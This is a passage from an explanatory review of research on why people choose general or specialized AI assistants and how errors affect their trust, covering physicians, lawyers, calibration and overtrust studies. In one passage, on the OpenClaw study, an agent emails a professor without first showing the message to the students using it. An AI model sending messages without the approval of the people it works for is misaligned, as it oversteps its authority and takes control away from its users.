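The word "external" also matters because it excludes the chat assistant that the researchers provided. Wu and colleagues recorded 222 cases, across 72 physicians, in which the physician sent this assistant at least one message. Those physicians had only 144 cases in the condition that assigned it to them, so at least 78 of the conversations must have taken place in another condition, presumably the free-choice one, since the conventional condition did not allow AI. If so, physicians used the study's own general assistant for at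 least 39% of the free-choice plans, well above the share for OpenEvidence.

Physicians may have chosen this assistant mostly because it was convenient, and because some had just used it for another patient. They had little reason to think it more accurate than a clinical tool. In the paper's automated tests, clinical tools made fewer serious errors than general models.

### Office workers

The most widely quoted figures for office workers come from *The GenAI Divide*, which Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) wrote for Project NANDA, an offshoot of the MIT Media Lab that develops technical standards for AI agents. Between January and June 2025, they interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects. The table shows how far companies had got with each kind of tool.

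| Stage | General models such as ChatGPT | Task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| "Successfully implemented" | 40% | 5% |
| What success meant | The company reported deploying it | Users or executives reported a marked and lasting gain in productivity or profit |

Among companies that piloted a general model, 80% went on to implement one, compared with 25% of those that piloted a task-specific tool. VentureBeat reported that general tools reach production 40% of the time and task-specific tools 5%, but those are percentages of all companies, including the many that never tried a task-specific tool.

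Even 80% and 25% aren't comparable, because the task-specific tools were held to a stricter definition of success. Suppose 12 companies in 100 put a contract-review tool into daily use, and five of them saw a marked gain. The report would count only those five as successes, but it would apparently also count a company that bought everyone a ChatGPT account and noticed no gain. Challapally and colleagues also define success inconsistently, since their summary describes the 5% only as tools that "reached production".

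Raynovich (2025) objects in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* that the MIT NANDA report does not explain its sample sizes or whether each percentage refers to all companies or only to those that ran pilots. He quotes Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, who could not work out the basis for the report's headline claim that 95% of organizations get no return. Werbach pointed out that a tool that fell short of a "marked and sustained" gain could still have brought some return. He asked the project to publish its data or retract the report.

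Raynovich also suspects an agenda, because the report blames failed projects on tools that don't remember or learn, and recommends the kind of agent technology that NANDA promotes. His counter-evidence is a collection of more than 130 company success stories, which he admits is biased towards success. Challapally and colleagues call their figures only "directionally accurate", because they come from individual interviews rather than company records. The figures are too weak to show how much more often companies succeed with general tools.

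The interviews are more useful for understanding people's reasons. One corporate lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a specialized contract analysis tool, but she kept going back to ChatGPT for drafting. She found the tool's summaries rigid, whereas she could steer ChatGPT until she got what she needed. She also thought ChatGPT's output was better, although the vendor said its product used the same underlying technology.

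Price can't have been her reason for choosing ChatGPT, since the firm had already paid for the specialized tool, though her story is sometimes told as a $20 subscription beating a $50,000 system. She wasn't knowingly accepting worse work, because she thought ChatGPT's work was better. The specialized tool was also for analysing contracts, and she wanted help writing them. But she did not want to depend on ChatGPT for high-stakes contracts, as it didn't retain her clients' preferences and repeated its mistakes.

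The other workers who preferred general chatbots gave similar reasons: better answers, a familiar interface and greater trust. Lichtenberg (2025), in *The ‘shadow AI economy’ is booming*, writes that employees at more than 90% of the companies used personal AI accounts for work, while only 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions. VentureBeat described the first figure as 90% of employees, and a chart in the report is labelled that way too. But the report's text gives it as a share of companies, so a company with one such employee would count as much as one with a thousand.

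### Knowing that the answers are imperfect

None of these figures show whether people know how often their tools are wrong. In two sets of interviews, though, some people say they expect errors and use the assistant anyway.

CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes Northwestern University research in which all 20 interviewees preferred using AI to going directly to a news publisher. Nick Hagar, one of the researchers, said the interviewees knew the answers were imperfect but found a quick, condensed reply worth the trade-off for most purposes. They also called AI less biased and more comprehensive. In a separate study, 53 people told the Center for News, Technology, and Innovation that they liked being able to tailor the information to their interests. People in both studies wanted to avoid the advertisements and paywalls on publishers' sites.

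Hagar's interviews are the most direct evidence of people knowingly giving up some accuracy for convenience, though the interviewees may not have realized how much. Some trusted a summary because its citations included a familiar name such as CNN, often without opening the link, even though an assistant can cite a good article and still misreport it. Interviewees still turned to established outlets for deeper research and high-stakes stories, so they weren't applying the same relaxed standard to all news.

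*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider gap between trust and use in interviews with eight computer science graduate students. The students trusted teaching assistants, who had taught the material before and knew where people got stuck, but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They doubted AI but used it a great deal. One student called it "terrible at math" but added, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Another said they could check the AI's answers in private without being judged, and admitted to using it more than was probably wise.

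A textbook is also available at 2 a.m., so the student presumably meant the only thing that would answer a question. Someone who would otherwise stay stuck can sensibly use a less accurate tool, as in the tax example. A chatbot built only for electrical engineering, the subject of the study's test questions, would have been just as available and private. But it would be less likely to be open already, and it wouldn't help with the next night's statistics homework.

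Pal and colleagues conclude that trust depends on judgements about competence, while reliance depends on access and social comfort. Eight interviews can show that trust and reliance sometimes differ, but not how often. The researchers also relied on students' accounts of their own habits, and didn't observe how often students acted on wrong answers.

### Price, access, habit and employers

Price matters, though it doesn't always favour the general assistant. For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026), who works for the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants through an online panel in June 2026. About two-thirds of the ChatGPT users surveyed had no paid plan. A solo lawyer can therefore try ChatGPT for free before deciding whether to pay for a legal tool. When 8am asked what held firms back from adopting AI, 24% of respondents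 called cost a significant concern and another 40% a moderate one. In Atlanta, where OpenEvidence and ChatGPT were both free, most people who used AI chose the specialized tool.

Access probably explains as much as price does. The chat window provided in Wu's study was popular with its physicians, and the Atlanta clinicians could open OpenEvidence as easily as ChatGPT. Most of the physicians in the seven-country survey may not have had such a choice. General assistants have an advantage because one account covers every subject, so people are likely to have one open when a question comes up. Specialized tools can gain the same advantage by being part of software that people already use. Of the firms in the 8am survey that had adopted legal AI, 52% cited this integration as a reason, while 43% trusted its output more than a general tool's.

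Habit is harder to measure, because people also get into the habit of using tools that work well for them. Zou asked respondents to rate habit as a reason for their choice of assistant. The lowest average rating, from people who mainly used Claude, was 3.3 out of 5. Yet habit doesn't prevent people from switching when they think another tool is better for the job. 43% of respondents used different assistants for different kinds of task, and Claude was the main assistant for only 7% of people overall but for 33% of those who used AI for coding.

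Lawyers differ in the tools they use partly because their employers buy different ones. Among firms with at least 500 attorneys, all 40 that broke down their technology use had used legal-specific AI in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026). Only 3% of 8am's respondents worked in firms of more than 50 lawyers. If 8am had surveyed mostly large firms, legal tools would probably have come closer to general ones in use, or overtaken them.

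Buying a tool doesn't ensure that employees will prefer it, as the firm with the $50,000 contract tool discovered. Employers can increase the use of a tool without making it people's first choice, as with Microsoft's Copilot, a general assistant. In Zou's survey, 20% of Copilot's users had a paid plan from their employer or school, compared with 7% of ChatGPT's. Copilot was the main assistant for only 4% of respondents, although 35% had used it in the past month.

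8am takes the gap between personal and official use as a sign that many legal professionals use AI without their firm's approval. While 69% used general tools themselves, only 46% said their firm had adopted them. The gap was smaller for legal tools, which 42% used themselves and 34% said their firm had adopted. But 45% of respondents practised alone and didn't need anyone's approval. Some of them may not have counted their own ChatGPT account as adopted by their firm.

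Together, these four influences could produce most of the pattern even if people accept the same amount of error from both kinds of tool. A rough test is to look for cases where the influences favour neither tool, or favour the one people didn't choose. The Atlanta clinicians had two free tools and mostly chose the specialist one, while the corporate lawyer chose ChatGPT over a specialist tool that was already paid for. If generality had a strong effect of its own, the clinicians should have leaned towards ChatGPT too, unless they thought OpenEvidence was much more accurate.

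### What use can reveal about acceptance thresholds

OpenEvidence calls revealed preference "the most demanding metric of a clinical tool", arguing that physicians don't return to tools that fail them. But physicians may also return to a tool because it is quick, or because they haven't noticed its errors.

A person's use of a tool can at most put an upper limit on her acceptance threshold, and only if she also says how accurate she thinks the tool is. Suppose a doctor acts on ChatGPT's answers about drug interactions without checking them, and believes that 90% are right. Her threshold for ChatGPT is then at most 90%, but it could be 60%. If she also acts on OpenEvidence's answers and believes that 95% are right, her threshold for OpenEvidence is at most 95%. The two thresholds could be the same, or either could be lower.

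To find the lowest accuracy a user will accept, a researcher would need to see her stop using a tool. If she used ChatGPT when she thought it was 90% accurate, but gave it up when a run of bad answers lowered her estimate to 80%, her threshold would be somewhere between the two. The researcher could compare this with her threshold for OpenEvidence if the two tools cost her the same and she used them for equally serious questions. A one-time survey of which tools people use can't show these thresholds, because it doesn't record when someone gives up a tool or how accurate she thought it was.

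A hospital could collect such records by offering staff a general assistant and a clinical tool through the same search box, both free. It would log which one they chose for each kind of question and periodically ask how often they thought each was right. Staff who regularly chose the tool they considered less accurate would be giving up accuracy for something other than price or access. The hospital would still have to ask them for the reason, which might be that they prefer the tool's shorter answers.

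## What does one mistake do to trust in the assistant's other work?

After the chatbot wrongly tells the worker that she owes no tax on her overtime, she might stop trusting it with her letters too, or she might forgive the mistake because it has written good letters for months. Experiments give some evidence of both reactions. When one function of a system fails, people doubt its other functions somewhat, but successes carry over too, and a general assistant has more chances to succeed than a tool that only does taxes.

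### How people react when a machine is wrong

In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), they found that people are less forgiving of an AI's errors than of a human's. Biswas and colleagues note that a few visible errors can lower trust more than the evidence justifies. People may therefore give up an algorithm that is better than the alternative.

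Dzindolet and colleagues had already suggested that this happens because people expect machines to be nearly perfect, which makes mistakes stand out. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) also mentions people's desire for perfect predictions as a possible cause. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that was supposed to highlight everyone near a railway track. Many started from the maximum score and subtracted points for mistakes. The AI lost about 30 points for missing a person, even one who was barely visible.

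A strong reaction to an error can be reasonable, though. Suppose the worker thinks the assistant is right 80% of the time, and is as sure of this as if she had seen it get eight questions out of ten right. One more wrong answer should lower her estimate to 8 out of 11, or 73%, while one more right answer should raise it only to 9 out of 11, or 82%. An error should therefore move her estimate four times as far as a success. If she had expected 95% accuracy, it should move her estimate 19 times as far.

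Biswas and colleagues used this kind of calculation as their benchmark and found that people revised their beliefs, on average, about half as fast as they should. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the 7,200 trials and found that this average combined two kinds of response. In 67% of trials, participants did not change their estimate at all after learning whether the AI was right. In the rest, they moved it about 95% as far as the benchmark. They were more likely to change it when the result was further from what they had expected.

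A participant who left the estimate unchanged may still have felt slightly less sure, so the 67% doesn't show that most results had no effect. But that figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single error usually destroys trust. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports similarly mixed reactions among people describing how false information from a chatbot had affected them. Of these, 49% said their trust had not changed, 20% that it had fallen a little, and 31% that it had fallen significantly. These are self-reports, and people who had given up chatbots may have been less likely to take part.

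Even several errors in a row may have little effect on trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a language model that had been wrong in the last four trials persuaded people as often as one that had been right. People may not have noticed the errors, so this doesn't necessarily mean they forgave them.

### Aversion and appreciation

Other experiments found that people prefer advice from algorithms, a preference Logg, Minson and Moore called algorithm appreciation. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarizes eight of their experiments. People gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, whether they were judging an image, forecasting a song's popularity or predicting romantic attraction. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own.

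Algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion are compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants received advice without first seeing the algorithm fail, whereas aversion mostly arises after people see a failure. Someone who expects a great deal of machines could prefer an algorithm's advice at first, then avoid it after seeing it make a mistake.

The review *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combines 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI to humans only when they think the AI is more capable and the task doesn't require attention to them as individuals. Where both conditions held, the average preference for AI was small, at 0.27 standard deviations. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random person rating the AI would give a higher score than one rating a human about 58% of the time.

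The other review covers 440 experiments with more than 76,000 people. According to *Not all AI is created equal*, from Esade, the business school of one of the review's authors, consumers responded most negatively to AI in high-stakes fields such as transport and law, and least negatively in business operations. Resistance has declined over time, especially since 2022.

MIT reports that people favour AI more when it takes the form of a physical robot, but Esade reports that robots provoke the most negative responses. Neither review isolates what a mistake does to trust, but they suggest that people may judge a general assistant very differently from one task to the next, because it both sorts data and gives personal advice. A specialized tool is more likely to do only one of these.

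### One level of trust for several functions

Researchers have studied the spread of distrust mainly in industrial and aviation systems, where one operator uses several automated aids. In the 1990s, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurization plant with three automated subsystems, one of which sometimes failed. People lost trust in the faulty subsystem but not in the others, a pattern called component-specific trust.

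In Keller and Rice's *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2009), 36 participants watched two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated flying a drone. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and one aid was more reliable than the other. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate for the whole system, called system-wide trust, instead of judging each aid separately.

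With only two gauges, people might not bother to tell the aids apart. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) therefore used four in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, with aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved participants' overall performance, but they still mostly treated the four as a unit, as shown by how often they agreed with each aid.

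A later experiment, *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (2013), used eight gauges, each with an aid. One aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were always correct, but people trusted those seven less because of the faulty one. False alarms lowered this trust more than missed faults did.

Suppose people averaged the accuracy of all of a system's functions. The table shows the result if one function is right 70% of the time, the others are always right, and people use them all equally often.

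| Number of functions | Accuracy expected of every function | Each perfect function underrated by | Faulty function overrated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 15 points | 15 points |
| 4 | 92.5% | 7.5 points | 22.5 points |
| 8 | 96.3% | 3.8 points | 26.3 points |
| 50 | 99.4% | 0.6 points | 29.4 points |

The more functions an assistant has, the less one faulty function lowers people's trust in each of the others, and the more people overrate the faulty one. With 50 functions, their trust in the good ones would barely fall, and they would expect the faulty one to be right almost every time. The greater danger of system-wide trust in a general assistant is therefore that people trust its weak functions too much.

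*Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reviews earlier experiments in which people lost some trust in reliable aids when another aid was faulty, but lost more in the faulty one. These experiments often put people under time pressure or gave them a second task, which may have left them little attention for telling the aids apart. Most were also short, and Lopez and colleagues note that the three studies that ran over several days were among the few to find component-specific trust, where people judge each aid separately. Someone who has used a chatbot for a year may likewise have learned where it tends to fail, provided they found out when it was wrong.

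### One voice or four

Lopez and colleagues then tested a setup closer to a consumer assistant. They asked 82 students to set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or by asking a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and the other half had a different assistant for each room, each with its own name and voice. The automation worked perfectly for the first 12 rounds. For the next 48, the living room lights worked only 60% of the time, while the other rooms stayed perfect. The students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 after each phase.

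| Room | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Other three rooms, on average | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |

Students who heard four voices lost trust only in the living room; the small fall in trust for the other rooms was not statistically significant. Among students who heard one voice, trust in all four rooms changed, which Lopez and colleagues take as a sign of system-wide trust. But trust in the three rooms other than the living room rose, so the failures did not make these students distrust the rest of the house. They distinguished more sharply between good and bad rooms than the students who heard four voices did.

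Perhaps the reliable rooms looked better beside the unreliable one, as Lopez and colleagues say an earlier study had found. Or the students may have been only then learning that the other rooms worked. Their rating of 46 was far too low for lights that had never failed, but it may have been low because they had used the automation in only about a third of the first 12 rounds, or roughly four times per room. Learning can't be the whole explanation, because students with four voices also saw more successes later and didn't raise their ratings.

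The number of voices did not significantly affect how often students used the automation in each room. Students in both groups tended to avoid the living room assistant and do that job by hand, however the voices affected their trust.

An ordinary chat window resembles the one-voice house, so the result is some evidence that a fault in one function needn't ruin trust in the rest. But the fault in the smart home was very easy to locate, because rooms have names and the assistant announced that it had been unable to adjust the living room lights. A chatbot that gets the overtime exemption wrong doesn't announce its mistake. Even if the worker discovers it, it isn't obvious whether the fault is limited to overtime or extends to tax, law or anything involving numbers.

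### Which tasks seem alike

People carry their expectations of an assistant from one task to the next, even when the tasks are unrelated. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, the simulated assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. For every additional 10 points of accuracy that participants expected at the end of one task, they expected 3 to 4 points more at the start of the next. So if an error lowered the worker's estimate for tax by 7 points, she might start a different kind of task expecting 2 or 3 points less.

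Biswas and colleagues say a rational person would judge the system afresh on each task. That seems too strict, because the same system did all three tasks, and a system that is bad at grammar might well be bad at other things. How much a mistake on one task should lower trust in the others depends on how closely the tasks are related, which the participants had no way of knowing.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) define a human generalization function, which gives the probability a person assigns to a model answering one question correctly after seeing how it answered another. To measure it, they asked people how likely a language model was to get a question right, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

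For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate. Vafa and colleagues then trained a small language model to predict when people would. It predicted a revision 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers had collected extra pairs that were likely to change people's minds. The model predicted that a wrong answer about chemistry would make people reconsider a question about metabolism, but that a right answer about a television sitcom would do little to change their estimate for arithmetic.

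These judgements determine which tasks people give a model, so a better model can produce worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Suppose a user has ten questions of each type. She sees that the first model is good only at arithmetic, so she gives it only the arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. The second model's success at multivariable calculus persuades her that it can do any mathematics, so she gives it all 30 questions, and it gets ten wrong.

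If wrong answers cost nothing, the second model is still better, with 20 right answers instead of 10. But if a right answer is worth $10 and a wrong one costs $20, as in the earlier tax example, the first model earns her $100 and the second earns her nothing. The second model can do everything the first can, but she misjudges where to stop using it because of its pattern of success.

Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models. They scored each model on how well its answers matched people's predicted beliefs, and varied how heavily the score counted wrong answers. For a user who delegates whenever she thinks the model is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569 out of 1. For a user who requires 99% confidence, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller and weaker model, scored highest, at 0.392.

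The gap at the 99% threshold is tiny, and almost the whole score there comes from questions the model got wrong. The scores imply that people would have given GPT-4 a little over a 60% chance of getting those questions right, and Alpaca only a point or two less. The comparison also uses predicted beliefs and 500 sampled pairs of questions per model, so the exact ranking could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that people were about as overconfident when the best model was wrong as when the weakest one was.

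### Easy mistakes and strange ones

People without much experience of AI may judge it by what they know about other people, which Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) call human projection in *Human Learning about AI*. Someone who can solve an equation can nearly always add, so a person who fails at addition probably can't do much mathematics. The same inference can be wrong for an AI, which might solve equations even if it fails at addition.

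Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 problems from international school mathematics tests to the 2023 version of ChatGPT. It got 82% right, and did about equally well on the problems people found easy and those they found hard. But the 911 people who predicted its performance expected it to get about 90% of the easiest problems right and only 65% of the hardest.

Participants then saw ChatGPT get one problem right or wrong. A failure lowered their expectations of ChatGPT more if people usually found the problem easy. The researchers estimated that failing a problem that 9% of people get wrong lowered expectations by about 5 points more than failing one that 77% get wrong. In the train experiment, the AI lost about 12 more points if a human could easily have seen the person it missed.

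Successes also raise trust in an assistant's other work. In another experiment, 117 people repeatedly chose whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. Humans were better at the easy problems (78% right, against 66% for the AI), and the AI was much better at the hard ones (66% against 23%). After 60 rounds, the best policy was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI. Yet 34% of participants gave the AI everything when it had a name and a humanlike manner, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". On ten problems of each kind, giving the AI everything would lower the expected number of right answers from 14.4 to 13.2.

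Dreyfuss and Raux explain this with a model in which people believe that an AI has a single underlying ability. They reason that if it beats humans at hard problems, it must beat them at easy ones too. People who think like this adopt an AI for everything or for nothing, even when using it for only some tasks would be best.

One strange answer can also turn people away from a specialized tool. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some useless answers from Dewey, a chatbot that answers only parenting questions. Some were understandable misreadings, like advice on where to install a car seat when the parent had asked which brand to buy, and others were bizarre, like a recommendation of baby food. Other parents had rated both kinds equally useless, but the bizarre answers lowered trust 75% more. Only 39% of the parents who saw bizarre answers chose a link to the chatbot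 over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw understandable ones. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so parents who left because of a bizarre one gave up a good tool.

### Trust that varies by task

Users of general assistants trust them more for some tasks than for others. The 20 students in the OpenClaw study by Pochampally and colleagues trusted the agent least, at 3.10 out of 5, when it emailed a professor. Their trust was between 3.80 and 3.95 for the other four tasks, including checking which file to submit for a grade, which the researchers considered the highest-stakes task.

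If the students did the tasks in the order the paper lists them, the email came second and trust was back at 3.95 on the next task, so the loss of trust did not spread. However, the students were upset mainly because the agent had sent the email without showing it to them first, as all 20 pointed out, and they had no reason to expect this from a task that involved no sending. A factual error might have affected their trust in later tasks more, because it is better evidence of what the agent knows. Pochampally and colleagues suggest something similar, that people may carry over their view of an agent's competence but decide separately for each task how much freedom to give it.

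A larger survey found less variation. In December 2025, Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, asked 2,002 British adults how much they trusted the accuracy of chatbots' information, with each person asked about two of six subjects. The share who trusted it at least somewhat was 71% for public services, 70% for climate change, 69% for legal matters, 67% for health and 63% for elections. It was much lower only for personal relationships, at 38%. This fits the finding that people resist AI when a task requires attention to them as individuals.

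The similar figures for the other five subjects might mean that people apply one level of trust to anything factual, or that they think chatbots are about equally good at all five, which could be roughly true. Even so, these categories are too broad to help anyone avoid a chatbot's weak spots. The models that Drozdov and colleagues tested did far better on health law than on family law, though both count as "legal matters".

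How often people used chatbots predicted their trust in them better than age, education or politics did. People who used a chatbot at least weekly had three to four and a half times the odds of trusting one. Regular use may build trust that covers every subject, but people who already trust chatbots are also more likely to use them.

Participants in the study of hallucinations differed in how much an error affected their trust in other answers. After seeing an example, one said that "every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Another said their trust depended on the situation, and that they would never trust ChatGPT on important, complex questions in areas they knew nothing about.

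### Why breadth mostly cushions an error

An assistant's breadth probably protects its reputation more than it spreads the damage from a mistake, because its successes at other tasks also count. Suppose the worker delegates tax questions to any tool she thinks is right at least 84% of the time. She thinks the assistant is right 90% of the time, as if she had seen it get nine out of ten answers right. One tax mistake lowers her estimate to 82%, so she stops asking it about tax. But she still uses it for letters, and after it writes ten good ones, her estimate rises to about 90%, high enough for her to ask it about tax again.

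If her trust is system-wide, she now counts 19 successes in 21 tries, so her estimate returns to 90% and she starts asking about tax again. Even if she counts each letter only a third as much as a tax answer, her estimate rises to 86%, which is enough for her to start asking again. She has learned nothing new about how well the assistant handles tax. With component-specific trust, her estimate would have stayed at 82%.

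If the tax program had made the same mistake, she might have stopped using it and seen no later successes that could change her mind. She would then seem to forgive the assistant but not the program, even though she required 84% accuracy from both. This is an inference from studies of how trust in one function affects trust in another, since no experiment appears to have compared the same error in a broad tool and a narrow one.

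The tax mistake is also fairly unlikely to stop her from using the assistant for letters. If her estimate of its reliability drops by a few points, she will change what she does only if that estimate was already close to the minimum she accepts. That minimum is probably low for a letter she will read before sending.

Some mistakes should lower a user's trust in the assistant's other work. If it invents an official document to support a tax answer, she has reason to doubt every source it gives her, on any subject, whereas a misremembered income limit is mainly evidence about how well it knows tax. A mistake that a child wouldn't make may also lower her trust in its other work, but for a worse reason, because she assumes that whatever fails at something easy will fail at everything harder.

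Distrust can also spread from one product to another. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) describes research by Longoni and colleagues in which one AI's failure lowered people's opinion of other AIs more than one person's failure lowered their opinion of other people. Biswas and colleagues cite another study in which people who had seen one algorithm do badly became less willing to use unrelated ones. A mistake by the tax program's chatbot could therefore reduce trust in ChatGPT as well. If a company splits its assistant into specialized tools, one tool's mistake may still reduce trust in the others.

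## Do people accept the errors, or fail to notice them?

People who keep using an unreliable assistant may be tolerating its errors, or they may not know about them. If a chatbot wrongly tells a worker that she owes no tax on her overtime and she never finds out, her continued use of it doesn't mean she accepts the error. In experiments, people often judge a language model's wrong answers to be valid and feel sure of them, so much of what looks like tolerance is probably unawareness. But these experiments didn't compare a general assistant with a specialized tool, so we can't tell from them whether people miss more errors in one than in the other.

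Researchers can separate the two explanations by asking people how likely an assistant's answer is to be right. If the assistant is right 60% of the time, people who knowingly accept its errors will say about 60%, while people who haven't noticed them will give a higher figure.

### How accurate people think the answers are

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this with 301 people in the United States. Each person read a language model's answers to 40 questions, usually with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers also recorded each model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its answer, which chatbot users don't normally see.

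To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the estimates into bands and compared the average estimate in each band with the share of answers that were right. If the estimates in a band averaged 90% but 60% of the answers were right, the error for that band was 30 points. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| Model | Model's own confidence | People reading ordinary answers | People reading answers worded to match the model's confidence |
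|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.4 | 26.4 | 15.0 |
| PaLM 2 | 15.4 | 29.1 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.1 | 16.5 | 11.1 |

On the exam questions, most of people's error in judging the models came from overestimating them. People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would rate the right one higher only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

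The choice of questions may exaggerate some of the overconfidence. To cover every level of model confidence, the researchers included more hard questions than usual. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right but 85% of a larger sample, so a person who knew how well it usually did would have overestimated it here. This cannot explain overconfidence in PaLM 2, which got about half the questions right in both the selection and the full set.

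Longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at judging whether those answers were correct. Explanations with a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, raised confidence more than explanations of 24 to 34 words did. Even the short explanations made people more confident than they were in an answer with no explanation.

People also gave lower estimates when an answer began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, which produced the smaller errors in the table's last column. They chose the cut-offs between levels of confidence that worked best on the same data, so the improvement might be smaller in practice. The error for GPT-3.5 averaged 20.3 points across all the cut-offs they tried, still smaller than with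 ordinary answers.

Better calibration did not lead people to better answers on the exam questions. Someone can suspect an error without knowing a better answer. When people rejected a model's answer and chose their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

### Medical answers

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people notice poor medical advice. The researchers took 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, where doctors reply, and had GPT-3 also answer them. Four physicians judged the accuracy of GPT-3's answers, and the researchers classed 44% of them as low accuracy.

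The 300 participants had no medical expertise and were split into three groups of 100. The first group guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and was right 50% to 53% of the time. Its members were about as confident in their wrong guesses as in their right ones. The second group rated the answers without knowing who had written them.

| Answer | Called valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Willingness to follow it (1 to 5) |
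|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The low-accuracy answers did about as well as the doctors', and willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly between any of the three kinds of answer. For the third group, the researchers randomly named a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI as the source. The named source had little effect, except that people trusted the accurate AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them.

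The "low accuracy" label covers doubtful answers as well as wrong ones. An answer received it if, for example, three of the four physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes" when asked whether it was accurate. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. Six other physicians rated AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source and found no significant difference in accuracy, so the original labels may have been harsh.

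The doctors' answers were also a weak comparison, because they were brief forum posts, some with spelling mistakes, and participants found them harder to understand. Still, people called 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid, so in those cases they weren't knowingly accepting an error.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments for *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People could always decline to answer. Some could also ask Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that, as the researchers expected, almost always got these questions wrong.

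In one experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 44% of the time, while those who could consult it declined 3% of the time. When accuracy wasn't rewarded, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. Average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* presents these figures as one result, but they come from different combinations of experiments, and only one experiment measured confidence.

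The rise in confidence is the best evidence here that people fail to notice the errors. In the experiment that measured it, people who used AI and had no reward for accuracy got 10% of the answers right. If they had known how poor the advice was and followed it anyway, they should have reported low confidence. They may have taken their confidence from the model. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence an AI expressed, and stayed high after the AI was gone.

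Because the model was deliberately weak, the results don't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. Marcoccia and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the hardest question but often got the others right. Participants didn't know the advice was bad, which weakens the paper's argument that bad advice rules out sensible delegation. Someone who expects an AI to know about films has a reason to ask it, and a wrong answer carried no penalty in these conditions. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" as readily when the advice is usually right.

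In three of the experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for declining. The table shows the results of the first experiment to repeat this rule beside every question.

| | No AI, no reward | No AI, reward | AI, no reward | AI, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |

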